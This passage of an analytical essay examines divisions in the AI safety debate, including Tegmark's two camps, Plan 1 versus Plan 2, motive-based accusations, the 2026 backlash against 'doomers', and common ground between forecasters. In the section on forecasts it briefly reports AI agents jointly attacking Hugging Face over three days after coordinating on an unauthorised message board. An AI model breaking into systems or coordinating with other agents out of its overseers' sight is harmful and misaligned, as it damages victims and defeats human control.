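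A signature is good evidence that a person doesn't want to race, but a missing signature is weaker evidence that they do, because people had many reasons not to sign. Tegmark mentioned someone at a top company who would have signed but feared for his career. One commenter liked the condition about safety but not the one about public support, because majorities have sometimes opposed things that turned out well, such as seat-belt laws. Another said that the campaign's promise to take the future back from "Big Tech" might put off people who worked there. For example, if 100 safety researchers were divided equally between the camps, and 20 people in camp B signed but nobody in camp A did, 30 of the 80 who hadn't signed, or 38 percent, would still belong to camp B.

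A commenter who apparently worked at OpenAI disagreed with the statement itself. He wrote that there was no agreed definition of superintelligence, so a ban would be hard to implement and would probably drive development into secrecy. Tegmark had written that experts could settle the definitions once there was political will for a ban. Some critics thought it irresponsible to call for a ban without knowing how to carry it out safely. *AI 140 Trying to Hold the Line* replied that the alternative was to build superintelligence without knowing how to do that safely.

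Tegmark's other evidence for the camps was that they correlated with people's views on policy. He wrote that camp A tends to favour self-regulation and voluntary commitments, while camp B tends to favour legally binding standards, like the rule that a medicine must pass clinical trials before a company can sell it. He gave no figures for this correlation, and there are clear exceptions. Amodei, whom Tegmark places in camp A, has supported imposing rules on the whole industry. The commenter from OpenAI also wanted "thoughtful regulations", and mentioned colleagues who had signed a petition for SB 1047, a California bill that would have put legal safety duties on the developers of the largest models. Tegmark could still be right about the average member of each camp.

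### The objections

Hardly anyone in the discussion denied that the disagreement was real. A commenter who posts as Raemon thought that Tegmark's post was "roughly carving at some real joints" and that people needed to track the distinction, but he disliked the title because he thought it encouraged polarisation. Another commenter would have accepted a post that announced a major disagreement and urged people to act on it, but objected that "Which side are you in?" invited readers to think about sides instead of one particular belief. This commenter accepted that rallying a faction is sometimes right, but thought that anyone who does it on a forum meant for careful reasoning should admit the downside.

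One participant also argued against taking sides on tactical grounds. He thought that people who favour caution have the better arguments but are outnumbered, so they will do better in a discussion than in a fight. He cited climate change in the United States, where he said public doubt had grown even as the evidence mounted, because the question had become partisan. Someone replied that climate policy isn't partisan in most countries and that American politics is a poor guide to an international problem.

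Raemon also worried that the post would help bring the groups into existence. An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum shows how this might happen. After the writer there put most of the effective altruism movement in camp A, another user answered with a poll of the forum's readers, which had 39 votes. Thirteen percent wanted nobody ever to build artificial general intelligence, 26 percent wanted a pause now, and 21 percent wanted a pause if some particular event occurred. Only two people, or 5 percent, wanted to speed up AI in a safe American laboratory. The original writer replied that the poll included none of the movement's large donors, so it couldn't show where the movement's money and influence went. That is true, but it makes camp A a description of some funders and institutions, not of most people who call themselves effective altruists.

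Nearly a third of the voters chose "some other regulation", which doesn't show whether they wanted to race. Many commenters thought a single yes-or-no question couldn't capture the range of opinion. Raemon said, for example, that camp B includes both people who never want superintelligence and people who want to wait until someone can build it safely. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), by one of the statement's signatories, takes the second view and accepts that the risk need not fall to zero, only far below its present level.

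Several people replied that this difference could wait, because both groups would give the same advice now. One cited the campaign groups PauseAI and Stop AI, which disagree about what should follow a moratorium, though PauseAI considers them allies until there is one. Their alliance may be less secure than this suggests, because someone who most wants to wait until superintelligence is safe might still prefer building it soon and carefully to never building it, and so oppose any measure that would make a temporary ban permanent.

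Others felt they fit neither camp. One commenter proposed a camp D for people who think nobody can stop the race or control the result. Another had once wanted good people to build superintelligence before someone evil did, but gave up that view after realising how hard alignment was. They expected camp B to fail, so they worked mainly on making camp A less dangerous, while helping camp B to the extent that it had a chance.

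Perhaps the most damaging reply came from a commenter who was annoyed that Tegmark didn't seem to understand his position. He wanted the world to try for "great global coordination", wanted people to invest in safety in case the race continued, and thought that a relatively responsible company shouldn't stop on its own. These views answer three separate questions and are consistent. If a careful company stops alone, the lead passes to someone less careful, which wouldn't happen if all the companies stopped together. A person can therefore want everyone to stop and still not want Anthropic to stop first. Tegmark's division doesn't account for this view, although many people who work on safety at AI companies would probably recognise it.

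### The case for splitting the alliance

Tegmark's defenders thought that unity had drawbacks. One disliked polarisation but also feared that all their loved ones would be killed, and welcomed the post for breaking up a "conflationary alliance", which holds together only because its members use the same words for different things. "AI safety" covered both people who wanted to build superintelligence carefully (camp A) and people who wanted to prevent it, at least for now. The defender didn't think that people in camp A were immoral, but insisted on telling them plainly that their strategy would kill everyone.

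This is a strong argument for keeping the aims apart. Suppose a donor gives money to "AI safety" to help slow the race, and it pays for research that helps a company release its next model sooner. She has good reason to complain that one name covered both aims. A politician who hears that safety experts support a company's plans also needs to know whether those experts think anyone should build superintelligence at all.

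But the donor only needs to know what each project is trying to achieve, not which side its staff belong to. Sorting the staff into camps would often mislead her, because a researcher at an AI company can sign a call for a ban and someone outside the companies can oppose one. Some defenders replied that stated positions were too often insincere for such distinctions to matter, but that claim about motives needs its own evidence. Even if everyone is sincere, the argument for splitting the alliance depends on how much the two aims conflict.

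### Plan 1 and Plan 2

By 24 October, another LessWrong user had answered Tegmark with *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, which sorts strategies. Plan 1 is to seek international coordination to stop the race, and build aligned superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go as well as possible even if the race continues. People who think superintelligence built in a race would probably be catastrophic are more likely to work on Plan 1. Those who think a little safety effort might be enough, or would be easier than international agreement, are more likely to work on Plan 2.

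Part of the disagreement between them is therefore about whether countries and companies can coordinate. Katja Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questioned the common belief that they can't. She noted that several of the people who seem unable to resist the race also say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. A reader persuaded by Grace might move from Plan 2 to Plan 1 without changing their view of how dangerous AI is.

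The writer of *Plan 1 and Plan 2* argued that the plans aren't opposed, and that even people who put more hope in Plan 2 should often support Plan 1. A simple model shows why. Let c be the chance that coordination stops the race, and s the chance that superintelligence goes well if it doesn't. If we assume that coordination always leads to a good outcome, then

p(good outcome) = c + (1 − c) × s.

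Suppose an optimist thinks that c is 10 percent and s is 70 percent. Raising s by one percentage point improves the chance of a good outcome by 0.9 points, while raising c by one point improves it by only 0.3. But she should still give her money to Plan 1 if the money would raise c more than three times as much as it would raise s. This could happen because, according to the writer, Plan 2 already gets much more money, so the most promising work on Plan 1 may still lack funding.

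The formula treats c and s as independent, which one commenter disputed. If many experts work only on Plan 2, the public may conclude that the risks are manageable, and opponents of a slowdown can ask why the experts aren't calling for one. Suppose a project under Plan 2 raises s by one point but lowers c by one point. By the optimist's estimates, the project still produces a net gain of 0.6 points. By the estimates of a pessimist who thinks s is only 5 percent, it adds 0.9 points and subtracts 0.95, so it does slightly more harm than good. Two sincere people can therefore disagree about whether the plans conflict just because they disagree about s. The writer replied that people can limit the damage by working on alignment while publicly supporting a halt, for instance by signing the statement.

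The post itself sorts people. It divides the supporters of Plan 2 into those who sincerely want to help humanity and those who want status and have found reasons to get to superintelligence first, though it admits that there is a spectrum between them. The writer thought that the sincere supporters often share a community with the status-seekers and absorb some of their reluctance to support Plan 1. The writer predicted that asking everyone which side they are on would push these two groups closer together and away from the pessimists, until supporting Plan 1 became a sign of which side someone was on, and thought that this might already have happened to a significant extent.

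### The calls to slow down in 2026

Events over the following year seem at first to contradict this prediction. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which called for the ability to slow AI development. In September Amodei called for a slower pace, and Altman and Hassabis agreed with him. All three had signed the 2023 statement, and Tegmark had counted them in camp A. If support for coordination had become a sign of belonging to the other camp, they should have been less willing to express it.

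The letter asked for much less than Tegmark's statement had. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, explained that people could sign if they wanted to prepare to act, even if they thought it was too early to act or that there wasn't yet enough evidence. They didn't have to endorse a particular view of the risks. Employees could support the letter and still oppose Plan 1, so a long list of signatures wouldn't show that the camps had united. Mowshowitz complained that many opponents ignored these distinctions.

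Amodei's proposal is also hard to place on Tegmark's map. He proposes racing less, which moves him closer to the position that camp B's name describes. But he calls halting development undesirable, so he is no closer to supporting the ban that Tegmark used to separate the camps. In 2025 Tegmark could treat opposing the race and supporting the ban as roughly the same position, because few prominent people held one without the other. Lifland is even harder to place, because his support for a pause depends on whether China will negotiate. On Tegmark's definitions, he would be in camp B until negotiations failed, and closer to camp A afterwards.

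The prediction was about how safety researchers would respond to pressure from their own communities, so it wouldn't be refuted even if the heads of the companies had fully adopted Plan 1. Nobody appears to have asked the same researchers about international coordination in both 2025 and 2026. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 also gave people a strong new reason to favour caution, so researchers' overall support for a slowdown could have risen even if Tegmark's title made some of them less willing to support one.

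## Sorting people by their motives instead of their beliefs

Some of the people who wanted to split up the AI safety community in 2025 saw no point in comparing stated positions because they thought so many of the people stating them were insincere. Other writers in the AI debate make the same charge against people who fear AI, people who dismiss the danger, and whole companies. Sorting people by why they say something is much harder to check than sorting them by what they think.

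The recognition test, which asks whether people accept a description of their views, doesn't work for descriptions of their motives. If a journalist writes that Amodei wants to stop AI development, he can point to the essay in which he calls stopping undesirable, and she has to correct her description. But if she writes that he warns about AI to raise money, his denial doesn't settle the question, because he would deny it even if it were true.

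Claims about motives are also more likely to end a conversation, because they give the other side no argument to answer. In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis coined "Bulverism" for the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how he came to hold his view. Lewis thought people should show that a view is wrong before explaining why someone holds it.

### Baptists and bootleggers

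The economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983 to explain why some regulations win lasting support. Baptists in the American South backed laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers gained from the same laws, which closed their legal competitors that day. Yandle's theory explains who supports a rule, but it doesn't show whether the rule is good.

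The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) applied the idea to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from startups and open-source rivals. This is close to Yandle, but Andreessen then suggests that some apparent Baptists are bootleggers, because universities, think tanks and campaign groups pay them. He writes that AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers".

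A salary is weak evidence that money shaped someone's views on AI risk. A foundation that fears AI will hire people who already fear it, so its staff would be worried and well paid even if the money had never changed anyone's mind. It would help to know whether the fear or the pay came first. If a researcher published her fears years before anyone paid her for them, the pay can't have caused them.

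Andreessen's essay linked to several examples of people he considered paid to attack AI. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, checked one example and found researchers who already worked at Stanford and had reported many benefits of AI as well as some causes for concern. Jacobs called Andreessen's description a lie, which is also a claim about motives, because Andreessen may only have been careless.

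Andreessen concedes that attacking people's motives isn't enough, and argues that AI can't decide to kill anyone because it isn't alive and has no goals. He then explains why people believe in the danger. He thinks some exaggerate it to make their own work seem important, some do it for the money, and some belong to a cult. Lewis recommended this order, but the explanations depend on his argument about AI being right. People's motives can't settle whether a machine must be alive to pursue a harmful objective.

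Andreessen is open to the same suspicion, because his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), invests in the kind of AI startups that he thinks regulation would hurt. The firm also published the essay on its website. According to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023), he said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington. By his own rule, readers should discount what he says about regulation, though they would still have to answer his argument about goals.

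### The TESCREAL bundle

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticise people on both sides of Andreessen's quarrel. According to *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, the two coined that acronym in 2023 for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are overlapping hopes that technology will let people, or their artificial successors, surpass present humanity and, in some versions, spread through space. Rationalists try to improve human reasoning, and longtermists give great weight to effects on the distant future.

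In the discussion transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said the acronym began as shorthand. Torres and Gebru were writing a paper about influential figures such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had ties to nearly all seven movements, and listing the ties each time had become unmanageable. Torres described doomers and accelerationists as two schools within one movement that want much the same future but disagree about how likely AI is to kill everyone on the way.

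In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan considers the concept most useful for identifying assumptions that opponents share. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about almost everything, but both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread across the stars. An outsider who reads either of them without knowing this will miss much of what they are arguing about. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar.

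Gebru and Torres also make a claim closer to motives. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which summarises their paper, they trace the ideals behind much of the race to build artificial general intelligence to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They say that discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the AI movement, and that its members use the language of safety to evade accountability.

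Some of their evidence is specific. Globaia's summary mentions that the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society soon afterwards. It also describes a metric tested by the Centre for Effective Altruism that scored people partly by their IQ. This is good evidence about Huxley and whoever designed the metric. But an engineer who began to fear AI after the breach of Hugging Face may never have heard of either, and the history of an idea doesn't explain why she finds it convincing. Globaia adds that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies, and that not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all the views.

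Brennan argues that Torres rarely keeps to this distinction and treats people who hold one of the ideas as if they held them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to transcend humanity. In another reply, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh compared the concept to a conspiracy theory and pointed to a left-wing tradition within transhumanism. Brennan attributes the critique to Torres's rejection of technological progress, but allows that Torres may have overstated that rejection.

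Readers can assess one of the paper's arguments without considering anyone's motives or intellectual ancestry. In the abstract quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test an undefined system such as artificial general intelligence for safety, as engineers can test a machine with a specific purpose. Yudkowsky, whom the acronym covers, also thinks nobody yet knows how to build such a system safely.

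### Type 3 people and "C is fake"

People in the AI safety community also make claims about each other's motives. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* distinguishes sincere "Type 2" people from status-seeking "Type 3" people among those who try to make superintelligence safe without stopping the race.

One commenter doubted that any sincere Type 2 people existed. Another had talked to several people who seemed sincere and simply weren't convinced that alignment is extremely hard. This commenter listed ten biases that might be at work, including a desire for wealth, a fear of looking weird in front of friends and an inability to do nothing, and thought it mattered which was strongest. A popular book can make it more respectable to say that AI might kill everyone, which would help people who are afraid of looking weird but do little for people who want to be rich.

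The same commenter described conversations in which one person correctly senses that the other is biased, while the other correctly senses that the bias doesn't affect the point under discussion. The commenter then listed questions on which they thought sincere people could differ, such as whether an AI can easily learn to accept correction and whether a long pause would make the world less stable. People can argue about these questions without agreeing on who is sincere. The first commenter conceded that calling people insincere wouldn't help persuade them, but insisted that it was useful for understanding them.

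In the comments on Tegmark's post, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, one person suggested a group C for people who don't know whether anyone can stop the race or align superintelligence, and who want both efforts to have enough resources. Another replied, "C is fake". This critic thought that nearly everyone who claimed to belong to C in fact supported racing. The critic wanted to describe actual groups of people and organisations, and considered public statements about extinction too often insincere to be worth sorting.

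A third participant objected that some people do hold the view, and that nobody would call a group "male" just because 90 percent of its members are men. The critic answered that a snack cake made mostly of poison is a poisonous cake. A camp raises money, hires people and spreads opinions more or less as a unit, so an outsider has to accept or reject it as a whole.

The cake analogy is reasonable for a politician deciding how far to trust a camp's joint statement, but a funder can read each application and reject only the bad ones. The critic guessed that almost nobody deserved funding as a sincere member of C, but admitted that this might be wrong. At least one commenter in the discussion claimed a view similar to C's, wanting both global coordination and more safety research in case the race continued. Under the critic's approach, he could hardly have proved his sincerity, because anything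 he wrote would have been another public statement.

### The campaign against "doomers" in 2026

The charge that people worried about AI really want power reached a much larger audience in September 2026. A writer in the newsletter The Dossier argued that the tech and policy world usually presents the fight over AI as one about speed, when it is more about control, and that most "AI Doomers" want their own circle to control the technology. The writer described an ideological camp around the effective altruists of the San Francisco Bay Area and a corporate camp led by Amodei, and argued that both want like-minded people in charge. The writer also said Amodei's warnings help to promote Anthropic's planned share sale.

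The writer accepts that most doomers are sincere. The accusation is about what they would do with power, and readers can compare that with what they propose. The accusation doesn't fit Yudkowsky, whose proposed moratorium would have bound every company and government. The writer concedes that the hardliners want to halt AI entirely, but claims that they would prefer their friends to be in charge if AI proved inevitable. The article doesn't quote any hardliner who says so.

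The accusation fits Amodei better, since he does want careful companies to keep building. Whether his proposals would shut out competitors depends on their details, such as who chooses the outside evaluators and how they treat small developers. California's SB 1047, for example, would have applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

Similar accusations spread on Twitter after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September with a warning that reached 173 million views. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published on the site Model Republic, Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was spreading them. Using AI tools and keyword searches, he collected more than 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult", tied AI safety to the "woke left" or criticised METR. All nine became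 much more common right after Coxon's resignation.

Johnston found that many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or political groups working for it. Among them were a16z and Leading the Future, a political organisation that opposes strict AI regulation. The White House also shared a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Johnston concluded that the accusers were running the kind of concerted, well-funded campaign they accused the safety groups of running. He acknowledged that safety groups have plenty of money too, and that some of the busiest critics had no known ties to the industry.

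Johnston also has a stake in the debate. He founded the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns for tighter oversight of AI companies, and OpenAI subpoenaed the group in 2025 during the company's legal fight with Elon Musk. But readers can check his claims about the funding, because American election law requires groups such as Leading the Future to disclose their donors. Leading the Future's main backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Some people in the backlash accused safety advocates of trying to entrench OpenAI, even though Brockman was helping to fund a group on the other side.

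The evidence for coordination is weaker. A planned campaign could explain the surge of tweets after Coxon's resignation, but so could hundreds of people reacting separately to the same famous thread. Johnston's categories also include the argument that existing liability laws make new regulation unnecessary, which is an ordinary policy position. Private messages that set out a common plan, or payments for particular posts, would be better evidence than the tweets' timing.

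Counting tweets can also exaggerate the share of a camp with industry ties. Suppose 1,000 accounts criticise AI safety groups. Fifty of them have industry ties and post 20 times each, while the other 950 post once. The accounts with ties then write 1,000 of the 1,950 posts, or 51 percent, although they make up only 5 percent of the critics. A study that starts with the busiest accounts would find an industry campaign, perhaps correctly, but would reveal little about most of the critics.

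### When a motive matters

A bad motive doesn't make a belief false, but it can make a person's word worth less. Staff at the big laboratories see models before the public does, so outsiders often have to rely on what they say. How much a warning should change a reader's mind depends on how much more likely the speaker would be to give it if the danger were real:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning, if dangerous) ÷ P(warning, if not dangerous).

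Suppose a reader starts with a 10 percent chance that an unreleased model is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. An independent tester would warn her 80 percent of the time if the model were dangerous and 20 percent of the time if it weren't. The tester's warning multiplies the odds by four and raises her estimate to about 31 percent. If she then learns that the tester is a campaigner who warns about every model, she should go back to 10 percent. She has no reason to go lower, because a warning she would have received either way isn't evidence of safety.

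Motives can also make a warning more credible. An employee who would lose a large bonus by speaking out might do so 30 percent of the time if the model were dangerous and only 3 percent of the time if it weren't. His warning would raise a reader's estimate of the danger from 10 percent to about 53 percent. By the same reasoning, an investor's reassurance is weak evidence if he would call any model safe.

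A reader can check the steps of an argument herself, so the case for instrumental convergence is equally good whether a bootlegger or a Baptist makes it. The bootlegger's motive is only a reason to look for evidence he may have left out.

### What would justify a claim about motives

Funding is better evidence of a person's motives when their opinion changed soon after the money arrived, or when they would lose the money by changing their mind. Conduct matters when it contradicts what they say they believe. Andreessen advised readers to judge AI builders who warn about its dangers by what they do instead of what they say, but building AI would contradict Amodei's warnings only if he had said that nobody should build it.

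A commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* made a more specific charge, that Amodei had lied or been grossly negligent about whether Anthropic would push the frontier of AI capabilities. Checking this would mean finding out what he promised, to whom, and what Anthropic then released. But a broken promise might show only that he had changed his mind, so the best evidence would be private messages from the time.

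Such evidence has occasionally established the motives of a whole group. In 2006 an American federal judge found, from cigarette companies' internal documents, that the largest companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking. They had worked through joint organisations, and their files contradicted what they told their customers. But the judgment applied only to the companies on trial. Many smokers and some doctors had also doubted that cigarettes were deadly, and most of them were probably sincere.

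## Agreements that camp maps leave out

People can act together without first working out each other's motives. In the AI debate, members of opposing camps sometimes expect the same events over the next few years or vote for the same law. A map that assigns each person to one camp doesn't show these agreements.

### Forecasts, policies and reasons

People who disagree about AI can still share a forecast of what will happen, a policy they want, or a reason for wanting it. Agreement on one doesn't guarantee agreement on another. Two advisers may both expect AI to write most software by 2030, although only one wants the government to pay for retraining programmers. Two others may both want AI companies to publish their safety tests, one because she fears a rogue superintelligence and the other because he fears biased hiring software.

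In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called the last case an incompletely theorised agreement. People agree on a result, and perhaps on a narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on the general theory behind it. For example, some people may support a law protecting endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, while others support the same law to keep ecosystems stable or because they hope an obscure plant will one day provide a medicine.

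People can also agree on an abstract principle and disagree about what it requires in practice. Sunstein notes that Americans who favour racial equality are divided over affirmative action, and that legislators have often created regulators by agreeing only that the rules should be "reasonable" or "feasible". The philosopher John Rawls hoped that citizens with different outlooks could agree on abstract principles of justice. Sunstein was more interested in agreement on particulars, because judges have to decide many cases quickly and keep working with colleagues whose deepest beliefs they would rather not attack. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how judges who disagree about an abstraction turn to a more specific question.

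### The joint statement of November 2025

*AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" came out within two weeks of each other in April 2025, and many readers treated them as opposite ends of the debate. That July, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University hosted a two-day workshop. The participants included Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They looked for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none.

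Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* began as a statement that Carlini drafted from conversations at a conference called the Curve and elsewhere. Larsen, Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland rewrote it several times until they thought it represented their views. Its descriptions of both sides pass the recognition test, at least for the people who wrote them. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that their worldview and that of *AI 2027* leave little room for a middle ground, but people with incompatible theories can still predict the same events, just as two doctors who disagree about the cause of a fever may both expect it to last until Friday.

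Most of the agreement depends on strong AGI, which the authors define as AI that can do virtually everything humans can do, as well as top humans but faster and cheaper. They all expect AI to be a normal technology before strong AGI. Until then, they think people whose tasks AI takes over will probably be able to switch to others, and when AI automates one part of AI research, another part will hold up the rest. The *AI 2027* team adds in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI.

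Both sides also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade. This follows largely from the definition, because such a system would also be better than people at switching to new tasks. The two sides disagree about whether anyone could build it that soon. Narayanan and Kapoor think that scaling up models in a laboratory won't be enough, because strong AGI would need long interaction with the real world. They accept that their framework would have failed if strong AGI did arrive within the decade.

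Most of the other agreements also give way to disagreement once strong AGI comes into question.

| What both sides accept | What the *AI 2027* authors add | What Narayanan and Kapoor add |
|---|---|---|
| AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Some benchmarks are important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research | Benchmarks measure real work poorly, and people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
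| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Their median dates are 2030, 2033 and 2035 | They don't expect it any time soon |
| At the end of 2029, AI may still fail at tasks such as booking a flight | Developers will probably fix such flaws within ten years | It will probably take much longer |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Something more important than any earlier technology will follow very soon afterwards | Slow adoption will limit its effects, as with earlier technologies |
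| Nobody has solved alignment | Solving it is extremely important for strong AGI, because other controls will fail | Other controls will help to manage the effects of AI |
| Rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous | Self-improving AI could cause an explosion of capabilities | A lack of real-world data, among other things, could hold it back |

They agree more fully about what governments and companies should do now. Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should test models during and after training, and the law should protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. Governments need staff who understand AI. Nobody should give today's systems autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions, although the *AI 2027* side thinks people might hand over some important decisions once they have rigorous evidence that an AI is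 safe. Both sides also think it is generally good for AI products to spread through the economy, so people whom journalists call doomers agree with accelerationists on this point.

### How the forecasts have fared

By October 2026, the benchmark forecast had partly come true. The authors had thought AI might master even ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments that people can solve completely. When the test came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In September the foundation measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 percent on its standard set-up and 99.9 percent on one that used OpenAI's memory-management features.

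Events have also supported Narayanan and Kapoor's caveat about what such scores mean. One of the benchmarks the authors named was SWE-bench, a programming test. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI audited a widely used version of it and found that models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59 percent of them had faulty tests that rejected correct answers.

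Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what AI does in practice. In their first experiment with longer, messier tasks, an AI agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It made two errors, and a person had to fix one of them. The forecast about flight bookings concerns 2029, so it is too early to judge, but the experiment suggests that an AI can do well on a complicated task and still need human help.

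The expectation that AI research would speed up without racing ahead has held so far. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. Yet Epoch AI found in September that the best score on its index, which combines many tests, had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, close to its earlier estimate of 15. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' own authors rejected both results. This is what one would expect if judgement, rather than programming, now limits the pace of the work, though two papers are a small sample.

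The joint statement was less accurate about autonomy. It predicted that AI before strong AGI would be mostly a tool, unable to work autonomously for long periods. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so over three days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack after exchanging messages on a board that nobody had authorised. Three days may not count as a long period, and breaking into a company is a different task from running one, but few people would describe those agents as tools.

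The authors also forecast that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, and this too may be proved wrong early. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs that a computer can check. Whether they refute the forecast depends on whether mathematics counts as science and on how much people contributed. People's contribution is already in dispute in a case from biology. Anthropic said in September that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system, but a Copenhagen group says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

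A successful joint forecast doesn't show which side is right about the long run, because an event that both sides considered equally likely isn't evidence for either. A failed joint forecast can be more informative if one side thought failure more likely than the other did. The footnote about AI ceasing to be normal before strong AGI suggests that the agents' behaviour would be slightly less surprising on *AI 2027*'s view. The two sides said they were working together on measurements that would distinguish between their predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor also planned to turn HAL, their system for testing AI agents, into an early warning of when agents become capable enough to transform particular kinds of work.

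### AI ethics and AI safety

An older division is over which harms deserve attention. Researchers in AI ethics mostly study harms that present systems cause, such as discrimination and the mistreatment of workers, while AI safety researchers concentrate on systems that people might fail to control. In March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause, some ethics researchers objected that it emphasised speculative risks over harms the industry was already causing.

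Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, call the choice between the two camps a false binary. They describe the stereotype of each camp, but advise readers who are short of time to skip to the part that debunks it. They also dislike the usual names, because calling bias a "near-term" problem wrongly suggests that it will soon go away, and calling loss of control "long-term" ignores the possibility of serious harm within a decade. The attack on Hugging Face supports their objection to "long-term".

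Bristow and colleagues think that both camps want stronger regulation, often support the same proposals, and doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously. Both also fear that design mistakes will become harder to undo. The camps disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control. Safety researchers tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future people, while ethics researchers give priority to people who are already badly off. Knowing someone's camp is therefore little help in predicting which laws they support, but more help in explaining why they support them. Someone who thinks rogue AI is impossible will still regard money spent on preventing it as wasted.

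Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed that the two groups use Sunstein's idea. They thought it suited disputes that are unlikely to be resolved soon but involve an urgent practical problem. Their examples included limits on military AI, measures against AI-generated disinformation, and norms for publishing research that others could misuse. A researcher worried about election fraud and one worried about superintelligence could support the same publication rule.

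Stix and Maas found encouragement for unity in history. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on common standards for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. By contrast, they think nanotechnology researchers missed a chance to influence policy in the early 2000s, when a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced the field to a caricature. These cases make the advantages of unity plausible, but a few chosen examples can't show how often divided experts succeed or united ones fail.

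Other proposals rely less on formal agreements. Bristow and colleagues recommend testing disputed claims, such as whether the two camps really compete for money and attention. They also want more "surprising validators", people who admit when the other side is right. An ethics researcher who says some AI progress is real may persuade her colleagues more easily than a safety researcher could.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how far apart the AI safety and AI ethics communities are. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on either subject. They classified each author as pure safety, pure ethics or mixed by the keywords in their papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations were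 between people in the same category.

The method produces part of that figure, so it is weaker evidence of separate camps than it sounds. If a pure safety author and a pure ethics author wrote a paper together, its keywords would make at least one of them mixed, so by definition the two kinds of pure author never collaborate directly. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but shuffling removes this restriction, which makes the real network look unusually divided by comparison.

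Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51 percent were mixed, which suggests much more contact than the headline figure does. But a single mention of fairness in a career of safety papers could make an author mixed, and only 9.5 percent of the papers were mixed. Roytburg and Miller also found that chains of up to five collaborations connected 16.9 percent of pairs of safety and ethics authors, compared with 21.5 percent when they shuffled the labels. The communities seem somewhat separate, but we can't tell from the study exactly how separate, and it measures collaboration rather than agreement.

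To bring safety and ethics researchers together, Roytburg and Miller suggest tests that would require a model both to resist manipulation and to treat groups fairly. They also want joint conference sessions for papers that technical and social scientists write together. Finally, they propose sharing methods, so that ethics researchers could look for the causes of bias with the tools safety researchers have developed to study the inner workings of models.

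### The Senate vote of July 2025

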